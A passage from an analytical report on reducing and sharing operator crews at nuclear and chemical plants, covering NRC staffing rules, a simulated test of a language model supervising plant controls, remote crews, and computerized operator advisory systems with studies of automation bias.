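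NuScale, an American company whose plant design has one control room for several small reactors, had already won a similar concession under the older rules. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plants had to provide a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose abnormal conditions. In 2021, after reviewing a test of the proposed crew and an analysis of its tasks, NRC staff explained why they would accept a NuScale plan without a dedicated advisor. They said the design relied less on operator actions, a second senior operator could help the supervisor, and the crew would have ample time to ask for help from people off shift without putting safety functions at risk.

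Part 53 now offers comparable flexibility to every applicant. However, the NuScale decision removed only one job from the shift and left other operators in the control room, so it supports having a smaller crew but not eliminating the crew. The decision also depended on emergencies developing slowly, so a plant whose emergencies develop in minutes couldn't use the same argument.

The rules are still changing. The NRC amended Part 53 in October 2026, but according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the amendment concerns the use of evidence from government demonstration reactors. Part 57, a separate proposal for very small reactors, could change staffing much more because it would open the way to remote crews.

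### Letting software handle the abnormal condition

Where stopping is dangerous or expensive, an owner could try to automate the operator's response instead. Ordinary control loops can't do this on their own, because handling an abnormal condition requires working out what is wrong from incomplete readings and choosing a response. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Alhazmi gave that task to a large language model in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, which control engineers have long used to compare methods.

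The basic control loops kept running the plant. When a new alarm sounded, and at regular intervals, software sent the language model a summary of the alarms, trends and remaining distance to each safety limit. The model returned one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It could change a set point within fixed bounds, switch on ready-made protective controls, start a prepared procedure such as cutting production by a quarter, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. It could test an action on a simulator before choosing it, and a separate program checked every proposal and could reject it.

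Alhazmi designed 13 scenarios and ran each three times with different measurement noise, making 39 episodes of up to 48 hours each. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five drove the plant to an automatic shutdown under the basic controls, and three called for a change of product that the basic controls couldn't follow. The plant stayed within its safety limits in 24 of the 39 episodes under the basic controls alone, and in all 39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 supervising those controls.

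The fixed table of rules kept the plant running just as well. It took actions such as cutting production when the pressure became critical, without working out why the pressure had risen. This worked because engineers had already built a remedy for every dangerous scenario, and the basic controls left those remedies switched off.

The language model was much better than the rule table at finding the cause. It named the right one in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the table did so in 2. This comparison favors the model a little, because the table was not built to diagnose faults and because the model's diagnosis counted as right if it appeared at any point in the episode. The model's final diagnosis was less reliable. An unstaffed plant would still need a diagnosis, because cutting production may keep the pressure down for hours, but someone must eventually repair the fault and will have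 to know which part to bring.

In the experiment, the plant shut down in 3 of 156 episodes across four versions of the system, which used three language models. In one, the model misdiagnosed an upset in the feed as a sticking valve. In another, the model abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. In the third, the model reacted to a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and drained a vessel until the plant tripped. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, although only that one intervention did any harm.

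The checking program didn't prevent these failures because each action looked acceptable by itself, and only the sequence caused trouble. Alhazmi also repeated the 39 Claude episodes without the checks, and the plant again stayed within its limits every time. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own. But there was therefore almost nothing for the checks to correct in those episodes, so we have little evidence that they would protect a plant from a model making serious mistakes.

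Another result resembles Bainbridge's point that designers leave gaps for somebody else to fill. At first the summary listed the target for the product's composition beside the measured value, but didn't state the difference. In all three episodes where the target fell with no other disturbance, the model did nothing, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. Alhazmi didn't compare the model with human operators, so it's unclear whether an operator would have noticed the difference without help.

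The most expensive version of the software cost $2.32 per 48-hour episode, so running it continuously for a year would cost about $420, compared with Strobhar's figure of $300,000 or more for staffing one post around the clock. The $420 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system, which Alhazmi didn't estimate, and lost production, which may be the larger cost. In the dangerous episodes, the model held one of the plant's feeds about 19 per cent lower than the conventional advanced controller did.

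### What the simulation leaves out

The episodes contained almost none of the faults that plants keep operators in control rooms to handle, such as the failed controller and the cooling-water fault in the formaldehyde plant. Alhazmi injected no sensor or valve failures. A model that gets all its information from sensors might do badly when one of them is wrong, as half of Casner's pilots did when their airspeed readings were false.

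The permitted actions create a similar problem. They sensibly limit the damage a wrong decision can do, but they also limit the model to problems for which someone has prepared a solution. It can't tighten a leaking joint or invent a way around a blocked pipe. Alhazmi accepts that emergencies with no prepared remedy would be a harder test, and unforeseen emergencies are the main reason for keeping people.

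The emergencies also developed slowly. In one of the dangerous scenarios, the alarm sounded about 2.9 hours into the episode and the plant tripped at about six hours under the basic controls, which left enough time to call an operator in from home. The system also waited at least 15 minutes between requests to the model, by which time the whole emergency in the earlier staffing example would be over.

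The episodes are also too few to establish how often the system would fail. Even if the 15 dangerous episodes were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They weren't fully independent, because they came from five scenarios repeated with different noise. An owner would want evidence of a much lower failure rate before running the plant without a night shift.

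Such software could more realistically handle familiar, slow upsets, giving people more time for the rest. In the earlier staffing example, automating 15 of the 45 operator-minutes reduced the crew from four to three. To remove the crew altogether, the software would have to take over every task that can't wait for someone to arrive, including the physical ones.

### One crew for many sites

An owner who still needs operators for emergencies could share one remote crew among several plants. If ten plants each keep their own crew for an emergency that rarely happens, most of those operators are waiting for the same kind of event, and one remote crew could stand by for all ten.

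Ten plants like the four-operator plant would need 40 operators on duty if each had its own crew. Their combined routine work would occupy three people, or 7.5 per cent of what the 40 could do. Assuming for now that all the work can be done from a console, a shared crew of eight could assign four people to the routine work and keep four free for an emergency. Its utilisation would be 37.5 per cent, since eight people would share three people's work.

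Sharing would also give operators more practice. If ten plants each have one emergency a year and share five crews that take turns on shift, each crew would face two emergencies a year on average. If each plant had its own five crews, each crew would face one every five years on average. No other remedy considered so far gives operators as many real emergencies, although a crew that looks after ten plants may know each of them less well.

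The saving depends on emergencies happening at different times. If each lasts 15 minutes and they are independent, a second would begin during the first only about once in 390 years. Eight people could even manage that if they all dropped their routine work. A storm or power failure that hits all ten plants is another matter:

| Emergencies at once | Operator-minutes of work | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
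| 1 | 45 | 4 |
| 2 | 90 | 8 |
| 5 | 225 | 19 |
| 10 | 450 | 38 |

If a storm caused emergencies at all ten plants, the crew of eight could help two of them and would have to leave the other eight without help. If such a storm came once in 20 years, it would be about 20 times as frequent as emergencies overlapping by chance. A crew large enough for the storm would need almost all of the 40 operators, and they would again have too little to do.

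Field work limits the saving further. In the earlier version of the example with separate skills, 20 of the 45 operator-minutes were for field operators, so each plant would still need two people on site. A remote crew also depends on communications that the emergency may cut. At Yankee-Rowe, lightning knocked out the station's normal telephones. For off-site engineers, NRC guidance therefore calls for primary and backup links different enough that one event is unlikely to disable both. It also allows one engineer to serve several plants, provided the plants have similar designs and the owner has analysed the workload.

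Part 57, the proposal for very small reactors, goes further. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, it would permit remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. Many of these reactors should need little or no operator action when something goes wrong, which makes sharing an operator much safer. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called them "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored". NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

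The proposal would also let owners seek approval for fleets of identical reactors. Identical plants are easier for one operator to understand, but they are more likely to go wrong at the same time, because a design flaw or a bad software update could affect every reactor in the fleet, however far apart they are.

### The San Francisco power cut

A shared crew can be overwhelmed, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars drive themselves but can send requests for advice to remote staff in unclear situations. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service, CNBC reported.

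According to the account Waymo published a few days later, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

A long queue can build quickly even when a remote crew normally has plenty of spare capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, the cars send five requests a minute, so the workers are busy 25 per cent of the time. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes.

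The cars' requests were not independent, because the same dark traffic lights prompted many of them. Stopping works for a single train or car, but it added to the problem when many cars stopped in the same streets. The case is a real example of a shared crew facing the risk shown by the arithmetic, but it has limits as a guide to plants. The remote staff were answering questions, not controlling a dangerous process, and the company's figure of 7,000 counts successes without showing how many cars waited too long.

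Waymo responded mainly by trying to reduce its cars' need for help. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and admitted that it had designed the confirmation requests for an earlier stage of its service. A plant owner could do the same by designing each site to stay safe without help for the first hour of a regional emergency. The remote crew could then deal with the sites one after another, starting with the most urgent.

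## How are advisory systems meant to use operators' spare capacity?

A plant that needs a standing crew can still give it better software, such as an advisory system, which detects, diagnoses, predicts or recommends but leaves the decision to the operator. Such a system could reduce underuse either by taking over some of the work in an emergency, so that the plant needs fewer people, or by giving the existing crew worthwhile decisions to make in quiet hours. Those decisions could include how to improve output, how to plan a change in load, or whether a slight drift in a reading is the first sign of a fault.

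The term "operator support" covers both systems that remove work and systems that add it. The designers of the systems described here mostly set out to remove work. They worried about operators being overloaded during an upset but said little about their being underused beforehand.

### Removing emergency work or adding quiet work

In the earlier four-operator example, the worst emergency involves 45 operator-minutes of work, and each operator can do 12 in the 15 minutes available. The table compares different uses of an advisory system at this plant.

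| Use of the adviser | Emergency work (operator-minutes) | Crew | Normal work (operators) | Normal utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 45 | 4 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| Removes a third of the emergency work | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Adds quiet-hours work | 45 | 4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Does both | 30 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Removes all the emergency work that one person can't do | 12 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |

Cutting the work an emergency requires does little to reduce underuse, as calculated earlier. Adding 0.9 of an operator's workload during quiet periods helps much more, provided the crew can drop the extra work as soon as an alarm sounds.

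Utilisation alone does not show how well a plant could handle an emergency if its software failed. Two of the rows have the same utilisation, 30 per cent, but one plant has a single operator with routine duties and the other has four operators with extra duties. If the software failed during an emergency, the four operators could do all 45 operator-minutes of work in time, while the single operator could do only 12.

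An adviser can reduce the crew by more than its time savings suggest if it shortens a step that other work has to wait for. In an earlier version of the example, four operator-minutes of diagnosis had to come first, which raised the crew to six. If the adviser offers a diagnosis that takes only one operator-minute to check, the others can start after 1.25 minutes instead of five. Four people are then enough, because 41 ÷ (13.75 × 0.8) is 3.7. Saving the same three operator-minutes on tasks that people do side by side would reduce the crew only to five.

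However, a plant that cuts its crew this way depends on the adviser. Without it, the three operators in the second row would need almost 19 minutes to deal with the emergency. If the plant kept all four operators, they would finish in about 9.4 minutes with the adviser's help, instead of 14.1. They could then start five and a half minutes late, instead of 56 seconds, and still finish in time, which would make it much safer to give them other work. So the two uses of an adviser go together best if the plant keeps its staff and uses the adviser to gain time.

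### How an advisory system works

*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes an advisory system for nuclear control rooms that two US government laboratories, Idaho and Argonne, developed together. The system follows the steps a crew already takes when something goes wrong, from noticing the problem to confirming that the remedy worked.

Advisory software first has to detect the trouble. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which has a fixed limit, it compares readings with expected values and may detect a change while it is still too small for a person to see. It also has to rule out a faulty sensor. The Idaho design uses a program that learns how the plant's readings normally vary together, then looks for one that doesn't fit the rest. Thomas and colleagues chose this program largely because many of the alternatives raise too many false alarms.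 The designers of collision warnings for aircraft had the same concern, because they expected pilots to lose trust in a system that often gave false warnings.

Designers can base diagnosis on a model of the plant or on rules collected from experts. Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues explain in *Managing Abnormal Situations II* that expert rules are fast but fail in situations nobody anticipated. Models work better in those situations, but accurate ones are hard to build because most chemical processes are unique.

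Argonne's diagnostic program, PRODIAG, is meant to avoid both problems by modeling the physics very roughly. It treats each pump, valve or heat exchanger as something that adds or removes mass, energy or momentum, and tracks only whether readings are rising, falling or steady. Under one rule presented by the U.S. Department of Energy (2015), rising flow through a component and a falling pressure difference across it point to the opposite of a blockage. Engineers don't have to give PRODIAG a list of possible faults, so in principle it could diagnose one they had overlooked.

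The system then predicts how long the crew has to act. The Idaho display counts down to when the fault will require a reactor trip or another safety action. Thomas and colleagues call this a "shot clock", a term from basketball. Operators can investigate further or try a gentle remedy if there is plenty of time, or go straight to a drastic one if there isn't.

The recommendation comes from a table that matches each fault to a remedy and its written procedure. If the table has no entry for a fault, the display describes the fault in general terms and the operator has to decide what to do, according to a follow-up report with the same title, *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015). This limit is sensible, but it gives operators the least help with unfamiliar faults, which they have also practised least.

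The display also has to explain the advice, because operators can't sensibly approve a recommendation without knowing the reason for it. The Idaho version highlights the faulty section on a diagram of the pipes and gives the probability that the diagnosis is right. Ulrich and colleagues planned an optional layer showing the quality of the underlying data, hidden by default to avoid clutter.

The operator then confirms or rejects the advice. An operator who accepts it can carry out the procedure by hand, command one step at a time on the screen, or start an automatic sequence and interrupt it at any point. Afterwards, the software checks whether the readings are recovering. Alhazmi's language model did several of the same jobs, but it acted without a person's approval, so it replaced the operator's decision instead of advising on it.

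Operators can also turn the Idaho system off at any time and deal with the fault in the traditional way, but this is safe only if the crew is large enough to manage without it.

### A refinery adviser from the 1990s

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which grew out of Honeywell's task force on alarms, spent the mid-1990s building an adviser for refineries called AEGIS. In 1994 a US government programme made a $16.6 million agreement to support the work for three and a half years. Bullemer and colleagues divide the system into six parts. Four work out what is happening in the plant, set goals, plan how to reach them and carry out the plan. Another communicates with the staff, and the last reviews how well the rest are working.

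Setting goals is difficult when the diagnosis is uncertain. Bullemer and colleagues give the example of a one-in-eight chance that a chemical reaction is running away. Stopping it would halt the process for two to four hours, but ignoring a real runaway could ruin a $100,000 reactor. They leave open what the system should do. On these figures alone, the expected damage from letting the reaction continue is $12,500, so stopping is worthwhile if the lost production costs less than that. Any risk to people nearby would add a reason to stop.

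The first AEGIS prototype, completed in March 1996, ran on a simulated refinery unit in 22 scenarios. In the slow ones, a reading took an hour to drift by up to 15 per cent of its range, and AEGIS identified the problem on average before the drift reached 5 per cent. If a reading drifted steadily to the full 15 per cent, that would leave at least 40 of the 60 minutes before the drift ended. The second prototype, completed a year later, covered more than 700 pieces of equipment and 4,500 possible malfunctions. It could detect and diagnose problems and present them to the operator, but the developers had left recovery planning to the next phase.

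The consortium wanted to reduce the cost of upsets, which one estimate put at $20 billion or more a year in the petrochemical industry. AEGIS was therefore meant to take over some of the work in an emergency, but Bullemer and colleagues don't propose smaller crews or mention underuse.

The part of AEGIS that reviews the others would produce some work suited to quiet hours. Suppose the planning software assumes that boiler pressure can fall by 50 psi a minute, but on the last three occasions it fell by only 30 psi a minute. AEGIS would flag the difference, and somebody could correct the assumption or look for a fault in the boiler. Bullemer and colleagues expected most of this reviewing to happen offline and mentioned engineers as the people to act on it. An operator on a quiet shift could probably do some of the investigating.

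### Following a leak through the Idaho system

Thomas and colleagues work through the example of a leak in the equipment that purifies a reactor's cooling water and keeps the right amount in circulation. Some of the water continually leaves the reactor circuit, passes through purifying vessels called demineralisers and collects in a tank, from which pumps return it.

The plant is running steadily when a joint at one of the demineralisers starts to leak. Water escapes faster than the plant can replace it, so the level in the tank falls. The existing procedure requires the operator to trip the reactor, since a low level could damage the pumps. Thomas and colleagues think an operator would struggle to find the leak before having to trip the reactor.

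The adviser detects the falling level in the tank before it reaches the warning limit. It reports an unexplained loss of cooling water and shows a progress bar while it searches for the cause. It then gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the leak is in the demineraliser section, estimates the loss at 223 gallons a minute, and recommends the procedure for leaks.

The operator opens the procedure, checks that it applies and works through the steps. Two valve movements solve the problem. One sends the water straight to the tank, bypassing the demineralisers, and the other finishes isolating the leaking section. The operator can command each movement separately or let the software run both. The reactor has kept running throughout, and when the level steadies, the display suggests a procedure for refilling the tank.

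This example demonstrates only the display, because the software in the 2013 prototype already had the identity of the simulator's fault and only imitated the diagnosis. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the developers had simulated twenty faults in the same water system by November 2015. Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) dates the first successful demonstration with working diagnosis on the full simulator to 2017. Idaho National Laboratory's *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* describes two studies of the advisory system, in which three licensed reactor crews took part.

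In Thomas and colleagues' other example, a pump that returns water to the reactor stops. The software can't identify the cause but still recommends the procedure for an unexplained pump trip. The operator tries to restart the pump, fails, and starts another one. An advisory system can therefore save time without a diagnosis, as long as someone has written a procedure for the symptoms.

The Idaho system is meant to reduce operators' workload in fast-moving events and avoid unnecessary reactor trips. Thomas and colleagues complain of "underutilized" technology in the nuclear industry, not underused operators. Ulrich and colleagues remark that the controls need little intervention from operators when a plant is generating power and the grid is stable, but they don't treat this as a problem. They go on to explain why the plant needs operators for start-ups, shutdowns and faults. They justify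 the cost of an adviser by the downtime it could prevent, which costs $500,000 to $1 million a day. They expect savings on staff mainly from future reactors that automate more of the operator's procedures.

### One operator at four screens

A later Idaho project was more openly intended to reduce staffing. *Demonstration and Evaluation of an Advanced Integrated Operations Concept* (Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues, 2020) describes ADAPT, a system meant to let one operator run the main control room from a desk with four screens. One screen gives an overview of the plant, another an overview of the current task, and the other two are for carrying out tasks. ADAPT combines information from the control system, additional sensors and field staff. Its designers wanted to cut costs because American nuclear plants were struggling to compete with natural gas and renewable energy. Licensed operators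 from the Palo Verde nuclear station in Arizona gave their opinions of the design at a workshop.

A single operator wouldn't have to pass information around the control room, but would also have no colleague who might question a wrong diagnosis. In the four-operator example, the software would have to take over nearly three-quarters of the emergency work. Advice alone probably couldn't do that, because somebody still has to carry out the recommended tasks.

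*AutoGraph* (2025) also proposes going beyond advice. It describes a "knowledge graph" that would map how a control room's displays relate to its procedures. Software could use this map to help operators with a procedure or carry out the steps automatically. The paper's reason is that digital control rooms place new mental demands on operators, especially in abnormal conditions. Such software would be useful in an emergency, but automating routine procedures as well would leave operators with even less to do in quiet hours.

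### Advice on changing a reactor's power

OAPS, an advisory system from the French reactor company Framatome, comes closer to giving operators worthwhile decisions to make while the plant is running normally. *The OAPS solution* (Dupré and Grossetête, 2026) describes its design for pressurised-water reactors that have to adjust their power to suit the grid. Wind and solar farms sometimes produce so much electricity that its price falls below zero. Nuclear operators then want to reduce power quickly and raise it again when prices recover, sometimes with less than 20 minutes' notice.

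Changing the power can upset the balance between the top and bottom of the reactor core. Engineers measure this balance as the axial offset:

axial offset = (power in top half − power in bottom half) ÷ total power.

If the top half produces 52 per cent of the power and the bottom half 48 per cent, the axial offset is 4 per cent. In the plants for which Framatome mainly intends OAPS, control rods that strongly absorb neutrons move into the core automatically from above as the power falls, which pushes the remaining power towards the bottom. To keep the rods from moving too far, an operator adjusts the amount of boron in the cooling water by hand. Adding boron slows the reaction, and diluting it with fresh water speeds the reaction up. Neither upsets the balance between top and bottom much, because boron absorbs neutrons fairly evenly throughout the core.

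The operator has to plan well ahead, because an injection takes 5 to 15 minutes to affect the core. An operator who misjudges the delay can make the axial offset swing back and forth. After a power reduction, xenon, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core, and the operator has to add fresh water to compensate.

Fresh water also becomes less effective as the fuel ages. With new fuel, the power can change by 1 to 2 per cent of full power a minute, so going from full to half power takes 25 to 50 minutes. When the fuel is 80 per cent through its cycle, the limit is 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a minute, and the same change takes roughly three to eight hours.

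OAPS uses a mathematical model of the reactor to simulate many possible injection schedules. It picks the best one that stays within the plant's limits, and repeats the calculation as new measurements come in. The operator can see predictions of variables such as the axial offset, xenon, boron and rod positions up to 24 hours ahead. If the grid's needs change, new recommendations can appear within seconds.

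Dupré and Grossetête demonstrate this with two changes in turbine power, one after 20 minutes and the other after 100, each at 1 per cent of full power a minute. The operator enters this schedule and the desired axial offset, and OAPS previews the whole operation. It then recommends how much fresh or borated water to inject and keeps updating the advice. To avoid overloading the operator, it recommends a change only once every ten minutes.

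This gives a rough idea of how much work the advice creates. If each of the six prompts an hour took one operator-minute, an invented figure, they would occupy 0.1 of an operator. At three operator-minutes each, they would occupy 0.3, well below the 0.9 in the earlier table. The prompts also replace some manual monitoring and adjusting, which demands a lot of concentration. OAPS should therefore reduce the work at a plant that already varies its power, but it could add work at one that normally runs at constant power by making power changes practical.

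Framatome has since added three strategies. One finds the fastest rate at which the power can change without breaking a limit. Another allows a larger imbalance while the reactor is at half power, which cuts the water injected over a day by about 25 per cent and so reduces the waste water. The third stops the power from swinging between the top and bottom of the core about 50 per cent faster than the usual method, by deliberately making the imbalance worse at first.

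Choosing between these aims is a worthwhile decision for an operator, because it means trading off speed, waste and safety margins. Checking the resulting advice is harder, because operators can't measure the iodine and xenon that determine whether making an imbalance worse will help, so they mostly have to trust the calculation.

Very few operators have tried OAPS. Framatome's development team tested the basic strategy on a full simulator in 2021, and two certified operators from the French electricity company EDF did so in 2023. Framatome has tested the three newer strategies only on a simpler simulator. The demonstration with two power changes assumes that the operator follows every recommendation perfectly, so it can't show what happens when someone responds late or disagrees.

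Dupré and Grossetête want to "reduce operator burden" and make plants more flexible. They don't propose a smaller crew or mention underuse. One French reactor already controls its axial offset automatically, but converting an older plant would mean changing its control rods, repeating safety analyses and getting a new licence. A system that only displays recommendations needs much smaller changes. Operators would therefore keep these decisions mainly because automating them is expensive, and could lose them if automation became cheaper.

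### Finding enough work for quiet hours

Some advisory systems already offer tasks that would suit operators with little to do. Ulrich and colleagues describe one that the Italian engineering company Eascon installed at a power plant in Sicily. It helps with normal running as well as emergencies, and operators can use it offline for training. They list better operator skills as one of its benefits but give no measurements.

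They also describe software for NASA's flight controllers that predicts the effect of changing a value, and they hoped to add similar "what-if" predictions to the Idaho system. This could help underused operators by letting them try out ideas on a model instead of interrupting working plans as Hart's volunteers did.

*Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* argues for giving operators early warning of minor faults. A small leak may not be obvious until it reaches a critical level, but an operator who learns of it early has ample time to correct it. Operators can then do the work in quiet hours instead of during an emergency. If the crew in the example had three hours instead of 15 minutes, the same 45 operator-minutes of work would take up a quarter of one operator's time. But a sudden emergency gives no early warning, so the plant still needs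 a crew large enough to handle one.

Investigating early signs also couldn't fill much of a quiet shift. If each investigation took 20 minutes, the crew would need about 65 a day to occupy 0.9 of an operator. Even large plants don't have nearly that many faults, so most of the investigations would find no fault. Operators might then learn to ignore the adviser, as happened with alarms at the Australian gas plant. A plant would have to fill the time with a combination of a few credible investigations, planning and training.

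Some of these tasks are also easier to drop than others. Operators can abandon a plan or a what-if calculation immediately, but not a change in reactor power that is already under way. Water injected just before an alarm may not affect the core until 15 minutes later, by which time the emergency in the example would be over. Operators could plan such a change in quiet hours, but they shouldn't be counted as free while they carry it out.

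It may also be unwise to make changes at night just because the crew has time. Bullemer and colleagues say the goal of a refinery's night shift is to "survive the shift". Trying to raise output at three in the morning is riskier than trying it by day, when engineers are on site. The night crew could work out the change and leave the day crew to make it.

One advantage of early investigation over the other tasks is that it often requires information the software doesn't have. Field operators can check whether a sensor is right, and may notice an odd smell or sound that no instrument would detect. AEGIS let staff enter such observations to improve its diagnosis. But a field operator checking a suspected leak must still be able to get back in time for an emergency elsewhere.

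## Do advisory systems keep operators ready to act?

An advisory system might give operators worthwhile decisions to make in quiet hours but still leave them less able to act without it. Bainbridge raised this objection in 1983, arguing that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out what to do themselves, that their actions fit together less well, and that they get no practice in thinking. She added that if the computer only gives instructions for someone to carry out, the plant might as well have a machine carry them out, since a machine would be more reliable.

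Bainbridge's example of computer help making performance worse came from a talk A. R. Ephrath gave at a 1980 conference in Denmark. Performance got worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. But even a small burden could matter to the crew in the four-operator example, which has only three operator-minutes to spare in its emergency. If checking the adviser took four operator-minutes and saved none, the plant would need a fifth operator.

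H. W. Sinaiko, another of Bainbridge's sources, observed in 1972 that people let the computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If plant operators behave the same way, underused crews will rely on the advisory system just when they have time to think for themselves.

Advisers could help keep operators ready to act because they can do more than give instructions. An adviser could suggest possible causes and leave the choice of action to the operator, or show the reasoning behind its advice so that the operator learns from it. It could also prompt the operator for a diagnosis before showing its own. In the earlier example, each crew faced an emergency once every five years on average. If an adviser detected one small drift a week and prompted whichever crew was on shift to explain it, each of the five crews would practise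 diagnosis about ten times a year.

### Correct advice on familiar faults

A research group that includes Maria Chiara Leva of Technological University Dublin ran the most relevant experiments, using the simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 participants into four equal groups and analysed the results of 87. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered out unimportant alarms, and the third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same tools as the third plus an AI adviser, so comparing these two groups shows what the adviser added. The adviser detected the fault early, showed its possible consequences and listed the recovery steps, shortened to suit the current state of the plant.

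In the two tank faults, people with the adviser reacted and recovered the pressure sooner, and they set off fewer alarms. When the nitrogen supply failed, they also adjusted the pump more accurately, and the consequences for the plant were less serious. However, they weren't significantly more likely to avoid failure in either fault, though nearly everyone avoided it in the easier one anyway.

The adviser made no clear difference in the cooling-water fault, in which many alarms go off at once. This scenario most resembles the emergencies for which a plant keeps a large crew. People who had the adviser acknowledged more alarms, but their results were not significantly better. Filtering the alarms is a simpler remedy, and significantly fewer people failed with filtered alarms than with ordinary ones.

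Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the results, which disagree about the adviser's value in this scenario.

| Support in the cooling-water fault | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and the AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

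The regression probably exaggerates the benefit of each addition. It numbers the groups from one to four and gives that number a single coefficient, which pushes the estimates towards a steady rise or fall. The network doesn't have this restriction, but its ranking is uncertain too because each group has just over 20 people.

Reaction time was not a useful predictor of who would fail in either model. The number of alarms and the difficulty of the fault were much better predictors. So a faster first action, the adviser's most consistent benefit, may not do much to save the plant.

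Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without an adviser on the same simulator. The group with the adviser again acted and recovered sooner and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended in much the same state in both groups, and the group without the adviser scored higher on overall performance, which Abbas and colleagues describe as how correctly people stabilised the whole system.

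People with the adviser also scored lower on situation awareness, although Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that the adviser increased it. They may have based that claim on a comparison within the adviser group, where people who acknowledged more of the advice were more aware. Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser focused more on its suggestions than on the procedures. They also had smaller pupils and moved their eyes more slowly, which the researchers think may mean that they found the task less demanding or less engaging. That effect would help overloaded operators, but underused operators need work that is more demanding or engaging.

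These two papers share authors, a simulator and scenarios, and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Abbas and colleagues also summarise an experiment from the nuclear industry, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal condition. The software cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent.

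Correct advice therefore seems to speed up the response to a foreseen fault, contrary to Bainbridge's prediction. But she was comparing people who follow advice with people who can generate the right actions themselves. Most participants in these experiments were students, who would otherwise have had to look the answer up. The experiments can't rule out that a skilled operator would lose time by reading the advice.

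### When the advice is wrong or missing

In the formaldehyde experiments the advice was good. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as the best possible and measured people's errors by how far their settings differed from the recommended ones. Operators in a real plant can't assume the advice is that good, especially for faults nobody foresaw.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of looking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, reviews the research on people and describes two kinds of error that this bias leads to. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. For example, an operator might shut off a sound section of pipe because the computer reported a leak there. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem, such as a sticking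 valve, because the computer didn't flag it.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The designers had limited the technician's role to taking measurements, from which the system worked out the diagnosis. This didn't work well, because the technicians kept running into conditions the designers hadn't expected, instructions that left out a necessary detail, and mistakes that had sent the system in the wrong direction. Even to follow the system's advice properly, they needed the knowledge it was meant to replace. Technicians who followed the system passively did worse than those who formed their own view of the fault and used it to steer the system.

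Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested different forms of computer help in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots had to change their route because of bad weather. In one version of the software, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer could propose a complete route. Its proposals were sometimes poor because it didn't allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw a poor proposal tended to explore fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose that route than pilots who sketched their own. The pilots were experienced and free to reject the proposal, so leaving the final decision to a person was not enough to protect against bad advice.

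A more recent experiment found no clear benefit or harm from wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence in its answer, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. People adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not, but they were no less accurate overall than people without help, presumably because many would have got those questions wrong anyway.

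Whether an adviser helps overall depends on how much damage wrong advice does and how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators find a fault in time in 70 per cent of cases by themselves, 95 per cent with correct advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, then

success rate = 0.95*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*).

This exceeds 70 per cent only if the adviser is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. An adviser that is right on 95 per cent of familiar faults would raise the success rate for those faults to about 92 per cent. If it is right on only 30 per cent of new faults, it would lower the success rate for those to about 50 per cent. If wrong advice merely failed to help, as in the 2026 experiment, the adviser would not lower the success rate for new faults.

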